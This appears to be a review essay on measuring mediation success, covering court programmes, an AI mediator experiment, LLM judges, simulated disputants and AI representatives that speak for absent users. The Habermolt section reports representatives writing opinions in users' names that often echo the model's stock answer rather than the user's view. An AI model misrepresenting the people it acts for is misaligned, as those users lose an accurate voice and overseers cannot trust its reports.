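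Many judgments without a trial come in cases that nobody contests, for instance because the defendant never replies, and a court has little reason to send those to a mediator. If the unmediated group contained many such cases, 59% is the wrong baseline for real disputes. When every case that a judge decided without a trial is left out, 86% of the mediated cases settled and 92% of the unmediated ones did. The same records can therefore support a gain of nine points or a loss of six, depending on which cases are counted. The second calculation is not right either, since it also leaves out some real disputes, but it shows that the nine-point gain is weak evidence that mediation increases settlement.

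Random assignment removes this problem. Some of the Ohio courts assigned newly filed cases by chance either to mediation or to the ordinary process. Among these cases, 96% of those sent to mediation and 94% of the others ended in settlement or dismissal, while 3% and 2%, respectively, went to trial. There was no significant difference in how long the cases lasted. Across the Ohio courts that ran this pilot, mediators settled 54% of the cases that had a session, but most of those cases would evidently have ended without a trial anyway.

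The Ohio comparison may have missed some effects of mediation. Court staff recorded settlements and dismissals inconsistently, so Wissler had to combine them, and a dismissal can be a judge's ruling against the plaintiff. Mediation might have turned some rulings into agreements without changing the combined figure. Trials were also so rare that only a very large study could have detected a reduction in them.

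Eight studies in Wissler's 2004 review compared settlement or trial rates with those of unmediated cases. Half found a somewhat higher rate of settlement, or a lower rate of trials and rulings, among cases sent to mediation. The other half, including the Ohio study, found no difference. The favourable results do not appear to come from weaker designs, since three of the four studies that the review lists as randomly assigning cases found an advantage. These results suggest that court mediation sometimes adds settlements, but usually far fewer than the settlement rate implies.

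### Trials, time and cost

A settlement that would have happened anyway may still be worth having if it comes sooner or costs less. The California evaluation is useful here because it compared whole groups of cases, including those that never reached a mediator, instead of relying on the settlement rate. Anderson and Pi measured trials because the courts recorded them more reliably than voluntary settlements.

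In San Diego and Los Angeles, the two courts with good comparison groups and enough finished cases, the mediation programmes cut the share of cases going to trial by 24% to 30%. That is strong evidence that they had an effect, and Anderson and Pi estimate that it could free 521 trial days a year in San Diego and 670 in Los Angeles. But the effect is much smaller than the settlement rate implies. Even if 20 of every 100 San Diego cases had been heading for trial, far more than in the Georgia or Ohio courts, a cut of a quarter would have prevented five trials, while mediation produced about 19 settlements for every 100 eligible cases.

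Evidence from the other three courts was weaker. Contra Costa showed no statistically significant reduction in trials, although Anderson and Pi say the available comparisons were too limited to rule one out. In Fresno and Sonoma, too many cases were still open to tell. The programmes also included early conferences with a judge or court official, and some parties may have settled because of the conference or because they knew mediation was coming.

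The time savings were modest in the two big courts. San Diego's larger cases closed 12 days sooner on average, and Los Angeles cases 19 days sooner. Fresno, which had been slower to begin with, saved 39 days. These averages include both cases that settled in mediation, which closed earlier than similar cases outside the programme, and mediated cases that did not settle, which closed later. In one Ohio court, which did not put cases on the judge's calendar until mediation was over, cases that failed to settle took nine months longer than those that settled. In the other Ohio courts the gap was two and a half months. In Wissler's review, five studies found that mediation cases finished faster, four found no difference and one found that they took longer.

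Estimates of how much mediation saves depend heavily on the baseline. Anderson and Pi asked lawyers whose cases had settled at mediation to estimate how many hours they would have spent without it. The average estimated saving in the five courts was between 57% and 62%. When the evaluation compared the hours lawyers spent on these cases with the hours spent on similar cases outside the programme, the saving was 16% in San Diego, 20% in Fresno and 40% in Contra Costa. The lawyers' estimates may be higher because they imagined their cases going much further through the courts than most cases do. The evaluation's total of $49 million saved for litigants rests on lawyers' estimates of this kind.

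Wissler's review found little sign of savings in the stricter comparisons. Three studies that included both settled and unsettled cases found no difference in lawyers' hours or litigation costs. Another found that lawyers' fees were about the same for mediated and privately negotiated settlements, and lower for both than for trials.

### An AI mediator and a baseline

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) is one of very few studies of AI mediators to include disputes with no mediator. Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people online to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The language model GPT-4o played the buyer, who had bought the jersey for a sick nephew, believed that the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller had refused, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The two argued by text over the refund,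 the reviews and possible apologies.

Each dispute had either no mediator, a human mediator recruited from the same website with no required training, or an AI mediator. In the AI-mediated disputes, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5 rated how much the conversation needed a mediator, from one to ten, after each message. If the score was above seven, the full model wrote a message. Once the buyer and seller had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a deal or walk away.

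| Mediator | Disputes | Deals | Impasse rate | Deals expected at the unmediated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 47.3% | about 25 |
| None | 59 | 27 | 54.2% | 27 |
| Novice human | 50 | 21 | 58.0% | about 23 |

Of the 55 disputes mediated by the AI, 29 ended in a deal. Without a mediator, 27 of 59 disputes (45.8%) also ended in a deal. At that rate, about 25 of the AI's 55 disputes would have been expected to end in a deal without mediation. The human mediators' disputes produced about two fewer deals than expected at the same rate.

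None of these differences is statistically significant. If mediation made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps this large about half the time (p = .53). The AI's advantage over no mediator was seven percentage points, but with so few disputes, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points worse to 25 points better. An experiment would need about 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real seven-point gain. So the study doesn't show whether the AI mediator helps people reach agreement.

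The agreement rate also depends heavily on which disputes are studied. In the earlier collection of dialogues from which Hale and Gratch took the jersey story, about one dispute in five ended in impasse. They gave the buyer's role to an AI because they wanted disputes that called for a mediator, and more than half of their unmediated disputes ended in impasse.

The AI did better on other measures. Sellers' messages expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI stepped in, and their average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one. Human mediators had no significant effect. Hale and Gratch built a baseline for this measure too, by having the small model mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes and comparing the seller's messages before and after those points. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores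 matched those of human raters only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear and sadness.

They also tested whether the AI helped people find joint gains. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered. The buyer's points were fixed, with 57 on the refund. A party's score for a deal was

U = Σ w_i × ℓ_i

where w_i is the number of points the party had put on issue *i*, and ℓ_i runs from zero for the worst result on that issue to one for the best. A partial refund counted as a half. Adding the two parties' scores gave the joint points. To measure how much room there was for trading, Hale and Gratch used

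integrative potential = 1 − cos(buyer's points, seller's points)

which is zero when the two sides divide their points in the same proportions and rises as their priorities diverge.

When integrative potential was high, the parties earned more joint points with the AI mediator than with a novice human mediator. This interaction between mediator type and integrative potential narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). The comparison leaves out the unmediated disputes, so the AI may have raised joint points or the novices may have lowered them.

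There is a further problem, because Hale and Gratch gave every walk-away a score of zero. This means that

average joint points = share of disputes ending in a deal × average joint points per deal

If every deal had been worth 100 joint points, the AI group would have averaged 53 and the human group 42 because more of the AI's disputes ended in a deal. The result could therefore mean that the AI helped people make better trades, or only that it led to more deals in the disputes where priorities diverged. Hale and Gratch do not analyse the completed deals separately, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

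The messages offer some support for the first explanation. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, while the humans did so at 7%. The AI's suggestions were also more specific. One proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay for shipping, or keep it for a partial refund, with both reviews updated. The human examples only told the parties that both would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch say further studies are needed to confirm a link between these suggestions and the joint gains.

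Both the AI and the amateur mediators could see how the parties had divided their points. A real mediator has to work this out from what people are willing to reveal, so the AI's skill at suggesting trades may not carry over fully. The sellers' priorities were also not very stable, since the points they gave before and after the dispute correlated only moderately (ρ = .58). Hale and Gratch acknowledge that an amateur who may never have mediated before is a low standard for comparison.

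### When leaving is the better choice

Scoring a walkaway as zero means that any deal counts as at least as good as no deal. The bonuses followed the same rule, since neither the seller nor the mediator received one if either side walked away. If the parties agreed, sellers could earn up to $3.00 for a good deal, and human mediators earned between $1.50 and $3.00, depending on how much of the possible joint value the deal captured.

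Experimenters have to set some payoff for an impasse, and paying nothing gives people a reason to keep negotiating. A seller in the game who wanted the payoff should therefore have preferred almost any deal. In a real dispute, though, a jersey seller who walks away keeps the buyer's money and still has a bad review of the buyer online, two of the things sellers said they wanted. The average seller put 39 points on avoiding a refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping their own review up and 15 on an apology. The table applies those weights, and the buyer's fixed ones, to walking away and to three possible deals, none of which includes an apology.

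| Result | Buyer | Seller | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking away, as the experiment scored it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking away, if nothing changes afterwards | 14 | 55 | 69 |
| Partial refund, both reviews stay | 42.5 | 35.5 | 78 |
| Full refund, buyer's review removed, seller's stays | 57 | 46 | 103 |
| Partial refund, buyer's review removed, seller's stays | 28.5 | 65.5 | 94 |

The average seller does better by walking away than by accepting either of the first two deals in the table, but an agreement rate counts both deals as successes. The experiment's joint points are also higher for the full refund than for the last deal, although only the last deal leaves both sides better off than walking away.

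Whether leaving is really worth 55 points depends on what happens next, because the buyer might complain to the website or ask the card company to reverse the payment. If the seller were certain to lose the money, leaving would be worth only 16 points and all three deals would be better. A mediator who wants to know whether a deal serves the seller has to ask about this, just as a court mediator has to ask what a judge would probably award. Neither Hale and Gratch's scoring nor a court's settlement rate takes the answer into account.

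The choice of zero also affects a mediator's incentives. A human mediator in this experiment earned base pay of $3.50 and stood to lose a bonus of at least $1.50 if the seller refused a deal, even if the mediator realised that refusing would be better for the seller. The AI mediator had no bonus to lose, but its prompt instructed it to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement" and listed deadlock among the reasons to step in.

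## Language models as judges and as stand-ins for the parties

Hale and Gratch's experiment was too small to show whether their AI mediator raised the agreement rate, and real disputes are even harder to collect because mediation is confidential. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models where they once needed people. An LLM judge scores a mediation in place of a human rater. Simulated disputants, which are models prompted with each side's position, argue in place of the parties. An AI representative writes opinions and ranks statements for a real person who is not taking part.

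The Habermas Machine's reward model and Hale and Gratch's AI buyer already did some of the judging and negotiating, but people still ranked the final statements, and a human seller had to agree to any deal. In the work described here, a model does all the judging and negotiating.

### What a judge can tell from a transcript

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built from 330 civil disputes in a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the mediator and all the parties. The mediator receives the facts and proposes a solution, and the parties bargain over it for up to five rounds. Each party then accepts the final proposal, rejects it or says it is undecided, and the mediation succeeds only if all accept. When the parties had no special instructions, 82%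 of mediations succeeded.

The model also gives three ratings on five-point scales. It rates satisfaction while still in the party's role, and the prompt asks for the party's "true and honest" feeling about the outcome. It rates consensus and litigation risk (the chance that the dispute ends up in court) as an outsider assessing the whole mediation.

To check these ratings, Chen and colleagues recruited nine legal experts. Three experts rated satisfaction in 50 mediations, three rated consensus and three rated litigation risk. The researchers then compared the model's ratings with the majority view of the experts, using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

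κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each rating. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each call 70% of parties satisfied and 30% dissatisfied. They would agree by chance on 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 73%, kappa is 0.15 / 0.42, or about 0.36, which is the model's kappa on satisfaction.

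| Rating | Model and experts | Experts with each other | Different models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Consensus | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Litigation risk | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 to 0.77 |

On all three ratings, the model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the model, because its ratings are compared with a majority view, which smooths out individual quirks, while each expert is compared with other individuals.

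The result for satisfaction is weak whether one relies on the model's ratings or the lawyers'. Lawyers who read the same transcript agreed only modestly about how satisfied a party was, so a transcript seems to be a poor guide to satisfaction. A researcher could ask the parties to a real mediation, but the simulation has nobody to ask, so neither the model's ratings nor the lawyers' can be checked against a correct answer.

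On consensus, the three models agreed with each other much more than any of them agreed with people (last column). The models probably judge alike in some ways that the experts don't, so when a second LLM judge agrees with the first, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between two people.

The simulated parties' answers also depend on the model that plays them. When Chen and colleagues reran the same disputes with another model, GLM-4-Plus, the success rate fell from 82% to 71% while average satisfaction rose from 55 to 67 on a 100-point scale. Instructions in the prompt had larger effects. In a subset of 100 disputes where every party was instructed to avoid conflict, DeepSeek's success rate was 36%, but it rose to 85% when the parties could reconsider their approach during the conversation.

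When every party's prompt told it to put the other side's interests first, 97% of mediations succeeded, but satisfaction was slightly lower than with no instruction. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", in which parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The pattern is plausible in people too, but here it may mostly reflect the model following its instructions.

### Comparing the same dispute with and without a mediator

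The main attraction of simulation is that researchers can rerun a dispute without the mediator. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six scenarios from the teaching materials of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, such as a drug company and a health insurer negotiating a contract. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties. After each turn, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified each party's position and scored their agreement from zero to one. The main measure, consensus change, is the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

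Liu and colleagues compared conversations with no mediator, a generic AI mediator, and a "socially intelligent" AI mediator prompted to look for problems such as distrust or misunderstanding and choose a strategy for them. The table gives the average change in consensus, in percentage points, across 30 conversations.

| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
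|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The abstract of *ProMediate* highlights the last row, where the socially intelligent mediator beat the generic one by 3.6 points. But the first column shows that most of the consensus change in every row also occurred without a mediator. With parties who avoided conflict, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Judging a mediator by consensus change alone, like judging it by settlement rate, gives it credit for agreement that would have happened anyway.

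Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, built a no-mediator baseline into the score. They used an AI search agent to find real public disputes in eight fields, including healthcare, law and international relations, and another model to rewrite each as a fictional scenario. Each party has a private list of priorities and a fallback if talks fail. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the parties, and the mediator sees only what both sides know. The researchers ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept only those in which every run ended in impasse, until they had 40.

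They then ran each scenario under 15 conditions. One left the scenario unchanged, and each of the others changed one feature, for example by adding a third party, lengthening the history of the dispute, making the parties more emotional or giving them different cultural backgrounds. Each of eight LLM mediators handled all 600 combinations of scenario and condition, for a total of 4,800 runs. They paired each of these with a run of the same combination without a mediator.

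For every topic in dispute, a judge rates agreement from one to five. Yun and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from zero to one and average them across topics. If S_med is the final score with the mediator and S_unmed the final score without, then

consensus gain = 100 × (S_med − S_unmed) / (1 − S_unmed)

The consensus gain is the share of the disagreement left in the unmediated conversation that the mediator removed. Suppose a conversation starts at an agreement level of 0.3 and ends at 0.4 without a mediator and at 0.6 with one. The consensus gain is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%. ProMediate's measure would give the mediated conversation about 30 points, ten of which would have come without the mediator.

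The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, had an average gain of 34.4, compared with 25.9 across all eight mediators. Gains were largest in commercial disputes between buyers and sellers (41.3) and smallest in disputes within organisations (16.6). Yun and colleagues note that earlier research focused on buyer-seller disputes, so it may have overstated how well models mediate. The two commercial models they tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were small versions, so the results do not show what the strongest systems can do.

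Consensus gain clearly improves on an agreement rate, but it limits a mediator's gain to 100 points per run without limiting its losses. If the parties would have reached 0.9 alone and reach 0.7 with the mediator, the score is −200, enough to cancel two perfect runs. This may help explain why every mediator's gain fell, by between 14 and 67 points, when the parties were instructed to be accommodating, even though accommodating parties produced the largest consensus change in ProMediate. Yun and colleagues interpret the fall as a failure to adapt to one-sided conflicts. Accommodating parties may instead have come close to agreement on their own, which left little to gain and made small losses look large.

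The selection of scenarios may also inflate the gain in the unaltered condition. A scenario that settles without help 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row and entering the benchmark. If one of those failed runs then served as its baseline, as Yun and colleagues' description suggests, even a mediator that never spoke would appear to have helped. The effect on the overall averages should be small, because the unaltered condition is only one of 15.

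The strongest part of *SoCRATES* is its judge, which reads the finished conversation once for each topic, finds the turns where that topic came up or a party changed position, and carries the score forward between them. ProMediate's judge scores every topic after every turn, including topics nobody has just discussed, which adds noise. Yun and colleagues compared the SoCRATES judge with human ratings of 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. The correlation was 0.82 across all exchanges and 0.80 for the final ones, compared with 0.37 and 0.43 for ProMediate's judge and 0.33 and 0.53 for crowdworkers.

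The "experts" who supplied the human ratings were two graduate students, not professional negotiators, supervised by a researcher with academic training in negotiation. They agreed closely with each other. Unlike kappa, a correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge who rated every exchange exactly one point too high would still have a perfect correlation. On consensus, the correlation between Chen and colleagues' model and their legal experts was 0.67. *SoCRATES* reports a higher correlation, though on different conversations and with different raters.

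DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the parties, judges the result and is one of the eight mediators, which could favour it. There is little sign that it did, since it ranked third. Using a different model as the judge changed the average gain only from 25.9 to 26.5 and kept the mediators' ranking similar. The researchers also tried a different model as the parties with three mediators, which changed the size of the gains but mostly preserved the pattern across conditions.

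LLM judges therefore seem fairly reliable at reading positions that parties state in the text, but they have not been shown to judge reliably how parties feel. Yun and colleagues acknowledge leaving out satisfaction, fairness and the repair of trust because these depend on the parties' own perceptions.

### Endorsement when nobody has read the text

Simulated disputes use invented people, but Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), has real users. AI representatives handle most of the discussion for them. Each representative interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file, its memory. It periodically looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform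 then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the rankings, as the Habermas Machine does.

According to Low and colleagues, users "need not be present, or even aware of" most of the discussions their representatives join. Unlike the Habermas Machine, Habermolt has no step in which people rank the statements themselves. The winning statement's support is a model's prediction of how people would rank it, based on its notes from interviews that may have covered other subjects. Some rankings may contain even less information, because the platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until each representative returns to reconsider it, and the data show only one ranking by each representative in each discussion.

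Low and colleagues checked whether the representatives reflected their users by comparing the meaning of opinions within each discussion. They used a similarity score that is one for identical meanings. Opinions that representatives wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who gave them may have differed from other users. Still, the result suggests that the model's usual answer often replaced the user's.

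Users can correct their representatives, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted by the site had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or never checked. Each week, an LLM judge picks the action by each user's representative that it considers most likely to misrepresent the user, and the site emails the user about it. But the judge compares the action with the representative's memory, so it cannot catch errors in that memory.

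The designers also used LLM judges to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. For each representative, a judge read the user's profile and opinion and chose between two statements. One method, a single model prompted to be specific, won 26% of these comparisons when GPT-5.4-mini was the judge and 87% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Both judges rated Habermolt's own method as the most representative, but no user took part in the comparison. Asking a sample of users to rank the statements would show whether they also put Habermolt's first.

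### Can a simulated party's approval count as evidence?

The argument against relying on simulated approval is that a simulated party is not harmed by a bad deal, cannot break the deal later, and may be easier to satisfy than a person. If all three claims are true, a simulated party's acceptance is much less informative than a real party's.

A language model playing a tenant loses nothing if it ignores the priorities in its prompt and accepts too little, whereas a real tenant would lose money. It is uncertain how much this matters, because people in laboratory experiments, such as Hale and Gratch's sellers, also have little at stake. There is some evidence that models do not reliably pursue their assigned interests. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, found that models sometimes bargained in ways that did not match the priorities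 they had stated.

Researchers could partly make up for this by scoring each deal against each party's priorities and fallback. The scenarios in *SoCRATES* include this information, but consensus gain doesn't use it, so a deal in which one party gives in on every topic scores as high as one in which the two parties make a good trade.

A simulated party cannot break a deal, so simulations cannot show whether an agreement would last. The nearest substitute is Chen and colleagues' litigation risk score, on which their model and experts agreed more than on any other measure. But these forecasts cannot be tested, because no party exists who could sue. Scoring transcripts of real mediations and checking a year later whether the deals held would show whether such a score predicts durability.

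Whether simulated parties are easier to satisfy than people depends on the model. Kwon and colleagues simulated 250 disputes with each of four models, using the jersey dispute, and compared them with 248 conversations between people. In the collection from which the human conversations came, about one in five disputes ended in impasse. Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away in 53% of its disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did. Yet of the four models, Claude's mix of proposals, appeals to fairness and threats was closest to people's, so a simulated party can argue much as people do and still accept far more deals.

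Evidence from outside mediation suggests more clearly that simulated people are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on customer service tasks performed by an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar findings. These errors can also affect an AI mediator's training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, trained a mediator in a simulated environment on rewards from AI feedback. A mediator trained this way could learn to persuade parties who are easier to persuade than real ones.

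Giving the simulated parties personalities doesn't make them reliable stand-ins for people. Yun and colleagues showed that crowdworkers could usually tell which of two simulated parties had the more emotional prompt, but this shows only that the model followed the prompt. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, tested whether personality had the same effects in models as in people. No personality trait predicted how good a deal people got, but in all three models more agreeable parties got worse deals. Human sellers were more likely than human buyers to accept an offer, but in two of the models buyers were more likely to accept.

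One argument for simulation is that *SoCRATES* can run the same dispute thousands of times, changing one feature at a time, which no real court can do. It also harms nobody when a mediator behaves badly. The paired baseline removes some of the error from unrealistic parties. If a simulated party is too willing to agree with or without a mediator, much of that excess cancels out when the two runs are compared.

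This is a good reply, and it supports using simulation to find obvious failures and to choose which mediators to test on people. But the error cancels only if it is about the same in the mediated and unmediated runs. A model that is unusually responsive to a calm suggestion from a third party would agree more only in the mediated run, and the whole difference would be attributed to the mediator.

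A study could settle whether simulated parties can stand in for people by giving both the same disputes, with and without each mediator, and checking whether the mediators' gains and ranking match. The studies by Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Yun and colleagues did not do this. Chen and colleagues came closest, comparing 20 simulated mediations with versions that legal experts had written from the same case descriptions. Other experts found the two about equally good on most points. This shows that the simulated conversations are believable, but not whether real parties would have accepted the same terms, because the legal experts who wrote the comparison versions also made up the parties' lines.

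## Whether endorsement rewards vague statements

Participant endorsement and acceptance by simulated parties do not measure how much of a dispute a text settles. Critics of AI-written group statements suspect that the easiest way to raise these scores is to settle less. They usually call such statements vague, but a text can avoid a disputed point in several ways, some more harmful than others.

### Four ways to leave a point open

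Suppose a pub plays music in its garden. Some neighbours want the music to stop at 9 p.m., while the owner and his regulars want it to go on until midnight. Each of these sentences could win everyone's approval without settling the time:

- "Music should end at a reasonable hour." This is vague, because "reasonable" has no clear boundary. Everyone can see that 3 a.m. fails the test, but nobody can work out from the sentence whether 10.45 p.m. does.
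- "Music will end an hour before closing time." This is ambiguous if the garden closes at 10 p.m. and the bar at midnight. It has two definite readings, 9 p.m. and 11 p.m.
- "Music should end by midnight." This is general. Anyone can check whether the pub has complied, but every proposal in the dispute already meets the condition.
- "The pub will put up sound-absorbing panels and publish a calendar of events." This is silent on the disputed point, though quite specific about other things.

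The ambiguous sentence is the most dangerous because both sides can sincerely approve it without agreeing on when the music must stop. The neighbours may expect quiet at 9 p.m., while the owner expects two more hours of music. The vague sentence leaves the decision to whoever later has to apply the word "reasonable". A careful reader of the general or silent sentence can at least see that the time is still undecided.

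*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a household dinner to distinguish consensus from compromise. People who want chicken, beef or lamb may reach a consensus that they all want meat. They reach a compromise when they agree to eat chicken tonight, because that is what is in the refrigerator, and to leave the beef and lamb for another day. Everyone could endorse either result, but only the compromise settles what they will eat tonight.

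### The charge in three premises

The charge against endorsement is an argument with three premises:

1. A system that selects by endorsement returns the text that people approve of most.
2. People approve of a text more when it leaves the disputed point open.
3. A text that leaves the disputed point open serves people worse.

If all three are true, selecting by endorsement gives people worse texts than they could have had.

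The premise about selection is the least doubtful. The Habermas Machine and the earlier system by Bakker and colleagues both select drafts this way, and neither published procedure includes a step that checks whether the draft answers the question. But people can only choose among the drafts the system writes, so whether the winner takes a position depends on those drafts as well as on how carefully people vote.

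### When people would prefer the vaguer text

The following model is only an illustration and uses no data. Five people hold positions 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 on the pub's music, where 1 means a 9 p.m. finish, 7 means midnight and each step is half an hour. A draft statement takes the middle position, 4, which is 10.30 p.m. Its sharpness *s* runs from 0, when it mentions no time, to 1, when it proposes exactly 10.30 p.m. Each person rates it

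rating = 5 + s × (v − distance)

where the distance is how far that person stands from 4, and *v* is their taste for content, meaning how much they value a definite proposal for its own sake.

With v = 1, everyone gives the empty draft a 5. The sharp draft gets 3, 4, 6, 4 and 3, an average of 4, so the empty draft scores higher. In a group at positions 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the sharp draft gets 5, 6, 6, 6 and 5, an average of 5.6, and scores higher than the empty one. Endorsement therefore rewards vagueness where people are most divided.

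The size of the reward depends on the rule that picks the winner. If the draft with the highest average rating wins, the sharp draft wins when *v* is greater than the group's average distance from it. If the drafts compete head to head, as in the Habermas Machine's elections, *v* must be greater than the median distance. If only the least satisfied person's rating counts, *v* must be greater than the largest distance.

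| Rule for picking the winner | Divided group: sharp draft wins if v is above | Close group: sharp draft wins if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 2 | 0.4 |
| Head-to-head majority | 2 | 0 |
| Highest rating from the least satisfied person | 3 | 1 |

The rule that protects the least satisfied person gives vague text its biggest advantage in both groups. Konya and colleagues used a rule of this kind, max-min agreement, so that the larger side could not outvote the smaller one. Protecting the smaller side is still a good reason to use such a rule, because the neighbour who wants quiet at 9 p.m. has a real complaint about 10.30. But organisers who use one should check more carefully that the winning statements have some content.

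Majority voting can reward an empty draft, but it can also reward a sharp, one-sided one. Suppose three people want 9 p.m., two want midnight, and the sharp draft proposes 9 p.m. With v = 1, the three rate it 6 and the two rate it 0. Its average is 3.6, well below the empty draft's 5, but it beats the empty draft by three votes to two.

The model assumes that everyone values content to the same degree and that ratings change linearly with sharpness. Because of the second assumption, the winning statement is always either completely sharp or completely empty, whereas real drafts usually fall in between. Most importantly, nobody knows how large *v* is for real participants. It may be higher for people who came to end a quarrel than for people paid to rate statements.

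### Measurements of specificity

The best-known evidence against the charge that endorsement rewards vagueness is that outsiders rated the Habermas Machine's statements as more informative than those of human mediators. But the human mediators earned a bonus when their group preferred their statement, so they were writing for approval too. The comparison therefore cannot show whether writing for approval makes a text vaguer. A statement can also be informative about everything except the disputed point. For example, the pub's group could receive 120 helpful words on sleep, trade and the layout of the garden that don't include a finishing time.

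The choice of questions may also have hidden some of the problem. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers removed questions that seemed likely to draw out extremist views or offensive comments. This was a sensible precaution, but it probably left the experiments with fewer badly divided groups than real politics has, and those may be the groups where vagueness raises endorsement most.

No published study appears to have scored how specific AI-written group statements are on the disputed point and compared those scores with endorsement. In the nearest study, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, interviewed 90 people about the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic job applicants, then asked 44 university students to write policies on these issues. After each draft, GPT-4.1 read the interviews and predicted how strongly each interviewee would support the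 policy, and the students could then revise it. The students whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus. Some students could also listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their views, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

Ravi and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, score each draft for specificity from 0 to 3. A draft scored 0 if it took no clear stance, 1 if it gave a general direction, 2 if it set one definite parameter (such as a wage level), and 3 if it set several connected parameters. The model agreed closely with two human coders (κ = 0.90), though on only 12 statements. Drafts averaged 1.68 for students who heard the clips and 1.57 for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%.

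Ravi and colleagues conclude that quality and popularity are different things, because the students without clips got as much support as the others with lower-quality statements. But the study compares two groups of students rather than specific and vague drafts, so it doesn't directly test whether endorsement rewards vagueness. The quality score gives equal weight to specificity, justification and acknowledgement of opposing views. About four-fifths of the gap between the groups comes from acknowledgement of opposing views, and only about a tenth comes from specificity.

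The interviews with 12 of the students are more suggestive. One student without clips described adding words that would "mask the meaning of the statement itself", and another tried to "convolute" the text. A student who had heard the clips concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that vague or emotional wording sometimes won more agreement, especially among students without clips. One student found that adding a subsidy for small businesses did not change the model's prediction as expected, so the predicted support may have depended more on tone than on content.

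These students wrote for an AI judge, whereas the Habermas Machine is an AI that writes for people. Their experience shows that a score based on predicted approval can tempt a writer to be vague, but not how human raters respond. The topic also affected specificity much more than the clips did. On a 100-point scale, minimum wage policies scored 68 with clips and 62 without, compared with 44 and 42 for the hiring policies. A minimum wage policy almost has to include a number. The students may also have known more about the minimum wage, and they all wrote that policy first.

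Some evidence suggests that agreement can increase without talk becoming vaguer. In an experiment described in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), compared with groups without a facilitator, groups with an LLM facilitator that addressed the whole group sent 59% more messages agreeing with a candidate choice, made 35% fewer nonspecific contributions, and were more likely to vote unanimously. But the researchers counted chat messages and did not grade an agreed text. The members were also voting on candidate choices, so they could not have reached agreement by making a choice vaguer. An AI mediator that has to write the options itself could make them vaguer to win agreement.

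Some designers have tried to prevent empty statements. The system in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instructs its model to write "a single, clear stance" with a "VERY HIGH" level of detail and to avoid listing several viewpoints. It also sets a minimum length to keep statements meaningful. These instructions are practical there because the system produces a set of statements, each for people with similar views, so no statement has to please everybody. In the pub example, one statement could propose finishing at 9 p.m. and another at midnight. Such a set represents the group more accurately, but it doesn't settle the finishing time.

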